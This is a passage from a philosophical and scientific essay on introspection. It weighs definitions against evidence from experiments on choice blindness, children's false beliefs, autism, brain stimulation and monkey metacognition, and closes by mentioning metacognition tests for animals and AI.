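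Researchers disagree about whether any of this perception is unconscious. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many tests set the standard for unconscious perception too high. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* reports that people could identify briefly shown stimuli better than chance even when they gave them the lowest visibility rating. Those stimuli influenced only fast responses, whereas stimuli that people reported seeing also influenced slow ones. This difference suggests that people were not simply experiencing the lowest-rated stimuli faintly. But *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that even people who were confident they had missed an unexpected object knew something about it, and suggests that such people may under-report what they experience.

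Even if the digits really were unseen, it is not clear that Charles's participants were introspecting anything unconscious. A trace of the digit might have kept affecting them after they pressed the key, as if something in them registered "probably a 6" after they had answered "smaller than 5". They could then judge the answer wrong by comparing it with the digit, as they might mark somebody else's answer. This judgement would be about a digit and a key press, and would not represent a mental state. A confidence rating is more plausibly introspective if it reflects how noisy or reliable the person's own perception was. To test the consciousness condition, an experiment would have to show that people were monitoring that reliability and that the perception itself was unconscious.

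### When representing a state makes it conscious

On some theories, a counterexample to the consciousness condition is close to impossible. According to higher-order theories, of which David Rosenthal's is the best known, a state is conscious when its owner represents herself as being in it. This suggests a short argument:

1. A state is conscious if its owner represents herself, in a suitable way, as being in it.
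2. To introspect a state is to represent oneself, in that way, as being in it.
3. So every introspected state is conscious.

If the argument is sound, all introspected states are conscious, so adding "conscious" to the definition excludes nothing.

How much the consciousness condition excludes in practice depends on what "suitable" means. For Rosenthal, the representation must not seem to the person who has it to come from inference or observation. The man who accepts his therapist's evidence has a representation of his envy that does seem to him to come from such a source, so his envy stays unconscious. The consciousness condition would then exclude his case, but so would the distinctness condition.

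The second premise is also false on the liberal definition's *de re* reading. The creature that sees red when it is angry represents its anger, but not *as* a state it is in. On a higher-order theory, the anger is therefore not conscious, at least not because of the red. The consciousness condition, combined with such a theory, would exclude both this creature and the controller, which represents its states only as abilities to do things. It would in effect restore the requirement that introspection represent mental states as mental, which Kammerer and Frankish rejected and Stoljar never requires.

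Rosenthal does not think people introspect all their conscious states. In his view, the thought that makes a state conscious is usually unconscious, and a person introspects only when that thought becomes conscious too. Someone absorbed in a film may be consciously afraid without introspecting her fear. If the information in the unconscious thought that makes her fear conscious were available to her mind as a whole, the liberal definition would count that thought as introspection, and she would be introspecting throughout the film.

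This doesn't make higher-order theories circular, provided they can explain the relevant kind of representation without mentioning consciousness or introspection. But they undermine one reason for adopting the consciousness condition. The restricted class would have some unity if people could introspect conscious states *because* those states were conscious. On a higher-order theory, the states are instead conscious because their owner represents them. Someone who accepts such a theory should study the representation first and then use it to determine which states are conscious.

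### Introspection as evidence of consciousness

Scientists rely heavily on what people say about their own experience. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, calls introspection the basic source of evidence about consciousness, just as perception is the basic source of evidence about the world. It may therefore seem natural to look for introspection in other creatures as a sign that they are conscious. *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making* (2023), a reply about octopuses and their relatives, interprets Kammerer and Frankish as recommending this.

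Introspection seems hard to use as a test for consciousness under either definition. If introspection targets only conscious states by definition, researchers must know that a creature is conscious before they can say that it introspects. If the definition also allows unconscious states, they can show that a creature introspects and still not know whether it is conscious.

The first difficulty is mostly about labels. Researchers can establish that a creature represents its own states, ask whether this makes consciousness more likely, and decide afterwards whether to call this self-representation introspection in the restricted sense. Similarly, a doctor can use a rash to diagnose measles, even though she cannot call it a measles rash until she has made the diagnosis.

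The second difficulty is more substantial, though evidence does not have to be conclusive. How much a finding should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is in conscious creatures than in others:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if conscious ÷ chance of the finding if not).

Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that a creature is conscious, or odds of one to four. If the observed kind of self-representation is three times as likely in conscious creatures as in unconscious ones, finding it raises the odds to three to four, or about 43 per cent. If it is equally likely in both, the probability stays the same. Finding a very simple self-monitor, such as a network that predicts whether another network's answers are correct, probably raises the probability little, if at all, because engineers can build one without doing anything they have reason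 to think produces consciousness.

Even if participants in the masked-digit experiments monitored an unconscious perception, they were conscious people who probably judged consciously whether they had answered correctly. The results would show that a particular target of introspection need not be conscious, but not that a wholly unconscious system could introspect. They do give researchers a reason not to treat accurate confidence as proof that someone consciously experienced what they were judging.

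A theory of consciousness could link introspection to consciousness. On a higher-order theory, the right kind of self-representation would be enough for consciousness, so finding it in a creature would show that the creature is conscious. If consciousness is just access, then showing that a state's content is available for reasoning and report would be enough, and self-representation would matter only as evidence of that availability. On other theories, introspection might be neither necessary nor sufficient. But people who disagree about whether a creature is conscious usually disagree about the theory as well.

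Mckilliam's proposal starts from the many human cases where reports, behaviour and brain activity agree, so it needs no theory in advance. Researchers look for the natural kind that best explains this agreement, use what they learn about it to judge harder cases, and revise their account as they go. Mckilliam applies this to mental imagery. Most people say that imagining their house is a little like seeing it, but some say they have no such visual experience. Nobody can check this directly, but other evidence may show whether the two groups' experiences differ or one group is mistaken.

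Sceptics object that scientists trust the other evidence only because it once agreed with introspection, so it cannot be used to correct introspection. The example of thermometers partly answers this objection. People first trusted thermometers because they agreed with feelings of hot and cold, yet today anyone would trust the thermometer when lukewarm water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other. Mckilliam points out that the comparison is imperfect, because one bucket of water can't have two temperatures, but two people may well have different experiences.

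If the human cases turned out to share a mechanism that explained both introspection and consciousness, the same method could connect the two in other creatures. Finding that mechanism in an animal would be good evidence, because it would rest on more than similar behaviour. The method would be harder to apply to a system built very differently, which might share the functions found in conscious humans but not the biology. Human cases alone may not reveal whether it is the functions or the biology that matters.

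## Do people know their own minds by a distinct process?

Whether people satisfy the distinctness condition is partly a question for psychology. If people learn what they believe and want through the same abilities they use to understand others, then whatever weakens those abilities should also weaken self-knowledge, and people should misread themselves much as they misread each other. Psychologists have looked for both patterns since the 1970s. They have mostly studied beliefs, preferences, reasons and confidence, so their results provide much less evidence about how people know they are in pain.

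### What the rival models predict

Nichols and Stich propose a Monitoring Mechanism that copies a person's belief or desire to produce the belief that she has it. The mechanism needs no evidence about what she has said or done, but it only detects states. To explain why she holds a belief, or predict what she will want next week, she has to use a theory of mind, as she would for anybody else. Nichols and Stich therefore expect people to be good at detecting their current states and often bad at explaining them. They also expect to find people who read others poorly but monitor themselves normally, and people with the opposite problem. They suggested autism as an example of the first and some cases of schizophrenia as an example of the second.

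The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks children gradually build a theory of how minds work and apply it to everyone, themselves included. She thinks adults feel that they know their own beliefs directly because they are practiced at applying the theory, much as a chess master sees a threat at a glance after years of play. On her view, children should make the same mistakes about their own minds as about other people's, and stop making them at about the same age.

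Carruthers's mindreading system receives whatever sensory information is widely available in the mind, including sights, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, but not beliefs or decisions. Suppose the woman in the argument says to herself in inner speech, "I'm leaving." Carruthers denies that these words are her decision, because a decision settles what she will do, whereas she acts on the words only if she believes she has decided and wants to stick to it. She learns of the decision by interpreting the words. On his account, this doesn't feel like interpretation because the system operates on the assumption that minds have direct access to themselves. His account predicts that when the evidence is misleading, people will sincerely report attitudes they do not have and be unable to tell these reports from accurate ones.

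The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defends the simulation theory of mindreading, holds that reading other minds depends on introspection, rather than the reverse. To predict whether her brother will accept a job, for example, a woman pretends to have his wants and beliefs, lets her own decision-making run on them, introspects the resulting decision and attributes it to him. On this view, someone with a poor imagination might be bad at reading others and still know her own mind, but someone who couldn't introspect would be bad at both.

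| Model | How a person learns what she believes | If her mindreading is impaired | If her self-knowledge is impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Stich | A monitor copies the belief. | She can still monitor herself. | She can still read others. |
| Gopnik | She applies a learned theory to herself. | Her self-knowledge suffers too. | Her mindreading suffers too, unless she lacks only the evidence about herself. |
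| Carruthers | Her mindreading system interprets sensory evidence. | Her self-knowledge suffers too. | As for Gopnik. |
| Goldman | She introspects it. | She can still introspect. | Her mindreading suffers too. |

A shared system can fail on one task if it loses only the information that task requires, so the qualification in the Gopnik and Carruthers rows matters for the brain studies below.

### Reasons for choices

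In their 1977 review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by at a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The share of people choosing each pair rose from left to right, at 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. People explained their choices by the knit or sheerness of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

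Some critics doubt that position itself was the cause. The shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and favoured the pair they had seen most recently. If so, they were right to deny that position mattered, but they still did not mention the order of inspection.

In another experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's explanations of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other students, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. The two groups gave very similar answers, and both were mostly wrong, except about what influenced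 ratings of the applicant's intelligence. If the students who read the file had observed their own reasoning, they should have done better than those who were guessing.

The result fits Gopnik's and Carruthers's models well, but it doesn't count against Nichols and Stich, who also think people use a theory of mind to explain their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their current sensations, emotions and plans better than observers do. The shoppers were wrong about the reasons for their preference, but nothing in the study suggests that they were wrong about which pair of stockings they preferred.

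Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. On three of the trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one. Participants noticed at most 26 per cent of these swaps. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. One man who had preferred a woman without earrings said that he liked earrings. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. In a later study at a supermarket, people tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled the other, believing it was the one they had chosen. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

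Carruthers interprets this as self-interpretation based on evidence that someone has tampered with. The man sees a photograph he appears to have chosen, looks for something to like about it, and reports what he finds. He gives no sign of consulting a record of what he really preferred.

A defender of the Monitoring Mechanism can reply that the mechanism detects current states, and the man was describing a choice he had made some seconds earlier. He may also have changed his mind since. Johansson, Hall and colleagues later found that people who had been given the wrong photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. If the man already liked the face by the time he praised it, he was right about his current preference and wrong only about its history. In the study of altered political answers described earlier, many people who missed the changes were less sure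 of the altered answers, which also suggests that some trace of the original attitude can remain.

Choice blindness is therefore better evidence about memory and explanation than about how people detect an attitude while they have it. To distinguish between the models, an experimenter would have to catch someone misreporting a present attitude and have another way to find out what the attitude was. The experiments on implicit attitudes had the same difficulty.

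### What children say they used to think

A three-year-old sees a Smarties box and says it contains Smarties. The experimenter opens it to reveal pencils, closes it again, and asks what the child thought was inside before the box was opened. Many three-year-olds answer "pencils". They also tend to say that a friend who has never looked inside will think there are pencils in the box. In 1988 Gopnik and Janet Astington found that children who made one of these mistakes often made the other. The children could remember other facts about the past, such as which object had been in a toy house before the experimenters replaced it with another.

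In 2001, Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies of false belief and found that children did about equally well on questions about themselves and about others, and improved at about the same rate on both. This is some of the best evidence for Gopnik's theory, because if children had a working monitor for their own beliefs, one might expect them to answer questions about themselves correctly at an earlier age.

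But the question is about a past belief, and three-year-olds usually have no trouble saying what they think is in a box at the moment. Nichols and Stich's mechanism might have produced the belief "I believe there are Smarties in the box" at the time, without storing a record for later. Byrne's transparency rule could even explain the mistake. A child who finds out what she believes by considering what is in the box will now get the answer "pencils", and may give it when asked what she believed a minute ago.

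Some evidence suggests that people do know their own minds by a distinct process. In 1988 Heinz Wimmer and colleagues found that many young children could say whether they themselves knew what was in a box, but not whether another child who had just looked inside knew. Nichols and Stich think this suggests that self-monitoring develops first. Gopnik's supporters can reply that a child doesn't need a concept of knowledge to answer correctly about herself. She can try to say what is in the box and see whether anything comes to mind.

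Children begin to give useful ratings of their own confidence at four or five, around when they start to pass tests of theory of mind. *The future of metacognition research*, a review, treats this as indirect evidence that the two abilities are related. The evidence is indirect because children's language, memory and self-control improve at the same age, and any of these could help with both kinds of test.

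### Autism and confidence

Autistic people often find it hard to work out what others are thinking, so researchers have asked whether they also find it hard to judge their own thinking. Goldman, like Nichols and Stich, predicted that they would not.

*A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) combined 17 studies, with 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic participants. In most of the studies, people answered questions or learned material and judged how well they had done or would do. The autistic groups' judgements were less accurate on average, by 0.47 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.75). This is roughly what Gopnik and Carruthers would expect.

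The gap varied a great deal by age and task. It was 0.59 among children but only 0.27 among adults, with an interval that included zero. It was 0.45 for confidence in an answer already given, and larger for people's estimates of how many questions they would get right or had got right. On average, the groups did not differ in predicting whether they would remember something they had just studied. Carpenter and Williams conclude that this ability is probably intact in autism, but the evidence is shaky because the average includes two experiments from one article with large effects in opposite directions (−1.06 and +0.96).

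Different judgements about oneself may depend on different evidence, which could explain why some are impaired and others are not, even if a single system produces them all. For example, a student can use a word's length and familiarity to predict whether she will remember it, without representing her own mind. The smaller gap among adults could mean that autistic adults monitor themselves normally or that they have learned to compensate. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that autistic adults bet on their own answers as accurately as other adults but took longer, which suggests compensation.

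A more recent result is harder to explain that way. Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, tested 33 autistic people aged 16 to 35 and 33 matched controls on mental rotation, which involves imagining objects turning. The autistic group made more mistakes but had better metacognitive efficiency, meaning that their confidence separated right from wrong answers better than one would expect from their performance. They may have been relying on unusually detailed visual information, as Ordin and colleagues had predicted. A defender of the shared-system view could then say that better evidence made up for weaker interpretation. But if good evidence can always make up for weak mindreading, studies of autism will rarely refute that view.

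### Reading two minds at once

Even a reliable association between poor mindreading and poor self-knowledge would not show that one causes the other, because autism might affect two separate systems. To address this, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, also tried to interfere with mindreading in people who were not autistic (*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, 2020).

Participants looked at two patches and clicked on the one with more dots or, in another version, the one with the lighter shade of blue. They then said whether they were confident, and won or lost 30 points if they said yes but only 10 if they said no. In a second task, they instead chose between two shapes with the same stakes, and the instructions never mentioned confidence.

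In the first experiment, 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 others did both tasks. When asked whether they were confident, the autistic group had an average meta-*d*′ of 0.88, against 1.36 for the others. When they chose shapes, the averages were much closer, at 0.91 and 1.03. The difference between the tasks only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). Nicholson and colleagues suggest that people can choose shapes well without representing their own certainty, because an answer that comes easily feels good and people who feel good take bigger risks.

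In the second experiment, 160 students did one of the tasks, half of them while listening to actors speak short sentences. After each sentence, such as "That's not what I was told", these students judged whether the speaker was uneasy or provoked. Students who did this while reporting their confidence averaged a meta-*d*′ of 1.13, compared with 1.76 for those who only reported their confidence. The listening task made almost no difference to students who chose shapes (1.33 compared with 1.38).

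Any second task might distract people, so Nicholson and colleagues ran a third experiment in which new participants' second task was only to say whether the speaker was male or female. One group heard the original sentences, and the other heard sentences read in a flat voice with the words in reverse order, to stop them from automatically picking up the speaker's state of mind. Once the researchers corrected for performance on the basic task, neither group was reliably worse at judging their own answers than people with no second task, and both were better at it than people who had to judge the speaker's state of mind.

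This is the most direct evidence that judging oneself and judging others draw on the same resources. It supports Carruthers against Nichols and Stich, who would not expect listening for someone's mood to disturb a separate monitor. But the comparison with the group that heard the original sentences was borderline. Its Bayes factor was 1.41, which means that the data were only 1.41 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. Before the correction, that group's meta-*d*′ was 1.14, almost the same as the mindreading group's. As Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge, telling "uneasy" from "provoked" may also be harder than telling a man from a woman.

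They add that the dual-task result alone would also fit a view on which mindreading depends on introspection. If people read minds by introspecting a simulation, as Goldman thinks, a mindreading task will also use introspection. Goldman's prediction about autism has less support, though someone could keep his order of explanation and say that autistic people have trouble reading other people's minds *because* they have trouble introspecting.

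### Evidence from the brain

Brain studies from the past few years have mostly favoured separate processes. In *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* (Jiang, Wang and Wan, 2022), 28 people in a scanner judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated how uncertain they were. On other trials, they saw how hard the display was and how long somebody else had taken to answer, and estimated how uncertain that person had been. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex correlated with their own current uncertainty. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex correlated with the part of the uncertainty they attributed to others that difficulty and response time did not explain.

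The participants also used the same two cues to estimate how uncertain they themselves had been on earlier trials. They weighted the cues much as they did for strangers, although part of the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was active only when they judged their past selves. If even adults treat their own past minds somewhat like other people's, a child's mistake in the Smarties experiment about what she used to think may not be evidence of how she knows what she thinks now.

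Carruthers need not expect the same activity in both tasks, because he thinks they rely on different evidence. The activity in the cingulate cortex could also come from the uncertainty itself, rather than from representing it. When someone is uncertain about the dots, her brain contains both her uncertainty and her representation of it, but when she judges a stranger, it contains only a representation of the stranger's uncertainty.

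Stimulating a brain region can show more than scanning it, because stimulation tests whether the region matters to performance. Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025), in *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, applied a weak alternating current over the frontopolar cortex. Thirty-nine people chose between a small sum now and ten Swiss francs later, and rated how confident they were of having chosen best. They also did a false-belief task, in which a character sometimes didn't see a ball being moved. Current at five cycles a second made people's confidence a poorer guide to how clear their preferences were, but had no detectable effect on how they handled the character's false beliefs.

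This looks like the dissociation that Nichols and Stich predicted, but the current's effect did not differ reliably from that of a control current at ten cycles a second. The researchers had also expected the current to *improve* people's confidence judgements, as a weaker current had done before. Even a selective effect would not refute a shared system. The current reduced communication between the frontopolar cortex and an area that tracks how difficult a choice is, so it may have cut off evidence about the person's own choice without harming the system that interprets such evidence.

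Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, stimulated an area where earlier scans had found some overlap between metacognition and mindreading. Stimulation made the 35 participants slightly less confident overall, but no worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and it did not affect their performance on a similar false-belief task. Mattes and Soutschek acknowledge that this task may not be sensitive enough, because false beliefs should slow people down more than true ones, and the difference here was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.06).

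Both studies also tested whether people who were good at one task were good at the other. Mattes and Soutschek found a weak tendency for people who were better at one to be worse at the other. Kapetaniou and colleagues also report a negative correlation, which they treat as evidence against Carruthers. But their mindreading score appears to measure how much a false belief slowed people down. If so, a low score means better mindreading, and the result would support him.

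*Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* used much more data, from 390 people in eleven groups, and found patterns of brain activity that reliably distinguish thinking about one's own traits from thinking about someone else's. The patterns differed even within regions involved in both. This could mean that there are two processes, or one process applied both to oneself and to others. Also, a trait such as shyness is not a current mental state, so a person might think about it without introspecting.

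The studies make an entirely separate monitor for confidence less likely than Nichols and Stich supposed, but they do not establish that people judge their own confidence by mindreading alone. A mixed account fits the results better. Some signal of how well one is doing seems to arise without mindreading, and people may need some of the abilities they use to understand others to turn that signal into the judgement "I'm not sure." The studies concern only confidence in answers to small, artificial tasks, so they do not establish that people learn that they love their children or believe in God in the same way.

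### Sensations, and thoughts without words

Few researchers think people infer from their behaviour that they are in pain. Kammerer and Frankish note that philosophers and psychologists proposed self-applied theory mainly to explain how people know their beliefs and desires, not their sensations. Carruthers's model requires easy access to sensations, because he thinks people use them as evidence to infer their other mental states.

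The limited evidence available points the same way. In 1991 Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter asked young children about several kinds of mental state that had just changed. Three-year-olds could usually remember what they had seen, imagined or pretended a moment earlier. Their earlier desires were somewhat harder for them to remember, and their earlier beliefs were hardest. So the developmental evidence for a shared theory is strongest for beliefs and hardly extends to perceptions and images.

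Autism provides a similar contrast. In 1994 Russell Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith gave three autistic adults beepers that went off at random, and asked them what had been in their minds at that moment. They mostly described visual images. Nichols and Stich took this as evidence of intact self-monitoring, but Carruthers also thinks people have access to their images, so the result is consistent with both views. Access to imagery may also have limits. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* cites work in which autistic adults were less accurate than others at remembering whether they had perceived something or only imagined it, though that task also tests memory.

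Hurlburt's method has also produced one of the more awkward findings for Carruthers's view that people know their thoughts only by interpreting sensory evidence. When Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey gave beepers to 30 students, the students reported "unsymbolised thinking" in about 22 per cent of samples. They were thinking something definite, such as wondering whether a friend would be driving his car or his truck, but without any words or images. It is unclear what sensory evidence they could have been interpreting.

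Carruthers answers that the mindreading system works quickly and unconsciously, and could use the situation, the person's recent behaviour, or where she was looking. If a beep interrupts a student staring at a car park, for example, the system could use the direction of her gaze. This is possible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because some such evidence is nearly always available. Defenders of a separate monitor, in turn, can respond to any case where people are wrong about themselves by saying that the person was interpreting on that occasion and not monitoring. Carruthers complains that these defenders ought to explain why people never notice the switch from one method to the other.

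### What would follow for the definition

If Carruthers is right, and a distinctive process must have its own mechanism, people introspect some of their sensations and images but not most of their beliefs and decisions. If "distinctive" refers instead to the source of the information, the woman in the argument would introspect her decision to leave if she learned of it from the words "I'm leaving" in inner speech, but not if she learned of it from finding her coat in her hand. Stoljar's definition might still exclude her decision, because it requires the introspected state to be conscious. Carruthers argues that beliefs and decisions are never conscious, because people know them only by interpretation.

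Stoljar could accept all this as a surprising discovery by psychologists that people do not introspect many of the states philosophers thought they did. A defender of the liberal definition would object that people would still say what they believe, notice that they have made up their minds, and act on what they notice. If a definition excludes most of these cases because of how the brain turns out to be organised, the defender would count that against the definition.

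Arthur Eddington and Susan Stebbing had a similar disagreement about whether tables are solid. Eddington, a physicist, wrote in 1928 that the table in front of him was mostly empty space, and suggested that it was therefore not solid in the way it seemed. Stebbing, a philosopher, replied that people learn the word "solid" from things like tables, so physics could only have discovered what makes tables solid. Neither disputed the physics, and a better account of the atom would not have settled their disagreement.

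More data about self-knowledge would not settle the dispute between Stoljar and his opponents. If researchers could trace every step between a belief and the report of it, both sides could agree about which steps also occur when people read other minds. But the overlap would be a counterexample to the distinctness condition only if ordinary knowledge of one's own beliefs has to count as introspection, and no experiment establishes that. Using the overlap to prove that people don't introspect their beliefs would require assuming the condition.

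Evidence can still affect which definition is more useful. If self-knowledge and mindreading regularly fail together, researchers who study them separately may miss a common cause. If a separate monitor exists, it should have its own name. But usefulness also depends on what people want to know. The autistic adults in the betting study were as accurate about themselves as anyone else, but slower, and they may have used a different process. A teacher who wants to help students judge when they have revised enough needs to know how accurate their judgments are, whichever process they use. A scientist who treats people's reports as evidence of what they experience has more reason to care about the process that produced those reports.

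## Animals and distributed minds

Psychologists can usually assume that human adults are conscious and understand other minds. Each of Stoljar's conditions depends on one of these assumptions, and neither is safe for a monkey or an octopus. Suppose a researcher finds that a monkey keeps track of its own memories. Under the consciousness condition, she can't call this introspection until someone shows that the memories are conscious. Under the distinctness condition, she must compare how the monkey tracks its memories with how it learns about other monkeys' minds, and it may know very little about those. The liberal definition requires neither step, but she must still show that the monkey *represents* its memories, and researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone has shown that.

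### Tests an animal can decline

Most of the evidence comes from tasks with an escape option. The animal gets a good reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, or it can skip the question for a smaller, guaranteed reward. If it mostly skips questions it would have got wrong, it seems to have some information about its own chances of being right.

*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) describes a test of this kind, given to two monkeys. A monkey saw a picture on a touch screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from four. Before the four pictures appeared, the monkey had to touch a symbol. On two-thirds of the trials, it could choose between a symbol for taking the test and a symbol for declining it for a less popular food. On the other third, only the first symbol appeared, so it had to take the test.

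The forced tests show how well a monkey does when it can't decline. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60 per cent of trials and guesses on the rest, with one chance in four of being right. Its accuracy on forced tests will be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 per cent. It will also get 70 per cent of its chosen tests right if it declines at random, but all of them if it declines whenever it has forgotten.

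Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often after long delays, and when he had shown them no picture to remember. Learning to decline after a long wait could explain the effect of delay, but not why the monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones at the same delay. In the data for one monkey that Crystal (2019) reproduces, this advantage was largest at long delays. The monkey seems to have had information about whether it had forgotten the particular picture it had been shown.

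*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that monkeys also decline memory tests when they are likely to get the order of two images wrong, so they can do this with more than single pictures.

### Does the monkey represent its memory or the test?

In early experiments, monkeys could still see the problem while deciding whether to skip it. In one, a monkey had to judge whether a box on a screen was densely or sparsely filled with dots. It could have learned that boxes of medium density tended to lead to penalties, without having any information about its own uncertainty. Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, describe a later version in which monkeys got their rewards and penalties only at the end of a block of trials, and in a different order from their answers, so they could no longer easily link a box with its outcome. They still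 skipped trials, and sometimes skipped densities they were good at judging, which is hard to explain if they were responding only to past rewards.

These controls do not answer an objection from Carruthers. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) summarises it as the claim that a monkey with a weak memory may find the test risky or feel anxious, and so take the safe option. The monkey might be uncertain, and act on its uncertainty, without representing it, just as a person who steps back from a cliff edge in fear need not be thinking about her fear. All the monkey's mental states would then be first-order.

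Carruthers holds that self-knowledge depends on a mindreading system. He would be wrong about at least some self-knowledge if monkeys can represent their own memories despite having little ability to read minds.

Englund and Beran think the primate data satisfy two parts of the liberal definition, because the animals' responses target current mental states and help control behaviour. They are undecided about the third part, representation, because an animal without language can't declare that it is representing a mental state *as* a mental state. But they point out that Kammerer and Frankish do not require this.

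That answers only part of the objection. On Carruthers's account, the monkey's anxiety is about the test and does not represent the memory at all, even as a nameless feeling. Someone could reply that the anxiety represents the weak memory, because weak memories reliably cause it and its function is to make the animal act sensibly when its memory is weak. Whether this is right depends on what makes one thing represent another, which Kammerer and Frankish deliberately leave open. So two researchers could agree about everything that happens in the monkey's head and both accept the liberal definition, yet disagree about whether the monkey introspects.

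Some results fit Carruthers's account very well. In a study by Zakrzewski and colleagues that Englund and Beran describe, monkeys collected tokens for right answers and lost them all if they made a mistake. They could cash in their tokens at any time, even with a problem on the screen. The more tokens they had, the wider the range of difficult problems that made them cash in. An animal weighing risks would do the same.

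Other results are harder for Carruthers to explain. Subias and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers temporarily switched off parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at judging their memories but still remembered as well as before. In another experiment, monkeys bet more confidently on high-contrast pictures, although they remembered them no better. Monkeys therefore seem to have a confidence signal that can vary independently of memory. Carruthers could say that the signal is a feeling of risk, and that the frontal cortex helps to produce it. But he would then have to explain why a process that assesses how well the animal remembers, and can get this wrong, does not represent how well it remembers. The case that monkeys introspect in the liberal sense is therefore fairly good, though it depends on a generous view of representation.

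According to Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, rats can learn to pass a simple betting test, although they lack the anterior prefrontal cortex, which is important for human metacognition. They may judge their own answers by some other means, or the simpler tests may not require metacognition.

### Reading one's own behaviour

A newer proposal, *Submetacognition* (2026), applies an argument about mindreading to self-knowledge. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes pointed out that an ape can lead a rival away from the best food by tracking where the rival is looking, without representing what he thinks. According to the proposal, an animal can likewise control its own actions by tracking its own behaviour, without representing its mental states.

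Animals do produce evidence of this kind through their own behavior. Subias and colleagues describe three chimpanzees whose hands wavered more between the options on a touch screen as the problems got harder. A chimpanzee that noticed its hand wavering could skip the problem for that reason. This method would fail the distinctness condition, because anyone watching could infer the chimpanzee's uncertainty in the same way. The liberal definition would count it as introspection if the wavering led the chimpanzee to represent its uncertainty, but not if the chimpanzee had only learned to skip when its hand wavered.

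Hampton's monkeys had less of their own behaviour to use as evidence, because they had to decide before they saw the test. A monkey might still have noticed that it had looked away from the picture earlier. Another study that Subias and colleagues cite counts more directly against the proposal. Monkeys in that study relied on their own reaction times to judge their answers only when the researchers had disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, which suggests that they normally had better evidence.

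Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, distinguishes "public" signals, which an observer could detect, from "private" ones, which only the animal can. He reserves "introspective" for the use of private signals. This restriction is close to the source reading of the distinctness condition, and its usefulness to an experimenter counts in Stoljar's favour. It also applies to animals that cannot read minds, since it depends on what an observer could detect and not on how the animal understands others. But Subias and colleagues warn against dismissing metacognition whenever an animal uses outside cues, because people also use them when judging their own memories.

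### Comparing animals that differ in ability

An animal with a good memory can seem good at judging its memory, so researchers comparing species need to separate how well an animal does a task from how well it judges its own answers. Fleming (2023) calls the second ability metacognitive sensitivity, meaning the extent to which confidence follows performance.

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a betting test in which rhesus monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, they touched one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if they were right and nothing if they were wrong, while the low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

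In the example below, three imaginary animals choose between two answers without favouring either. As in the studies of unseen digits, *d*′ measures how well each animal does the task, and meta-*d*′ measures how well it judges its answers. Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ gives the animal's metacognitive efficiency.

| Animal | Right answers | *d*′ | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers | Meta-*d*′ | Efficiency |
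|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 84% | 2 | 59% | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| Second monkey | 84% | 2 | 45% | 22% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pigeon | 69% | 1 | 45% | 22% | 1 | 1 |

The second monkey and the pigeon bet in exactly the same way. But the pigeon has less information about the task and uses all of it when it bets, while the monkey uses its information poorly. This difference can't be seen from the bets alone, and ranking the animals only by their right answers would put the pigeon last.

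In *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI*, Stephen Fleming proposes using measures of this kind to compare humans, animals and machines. *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* applies an uncertainty test from animal psychology to vision language models and to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

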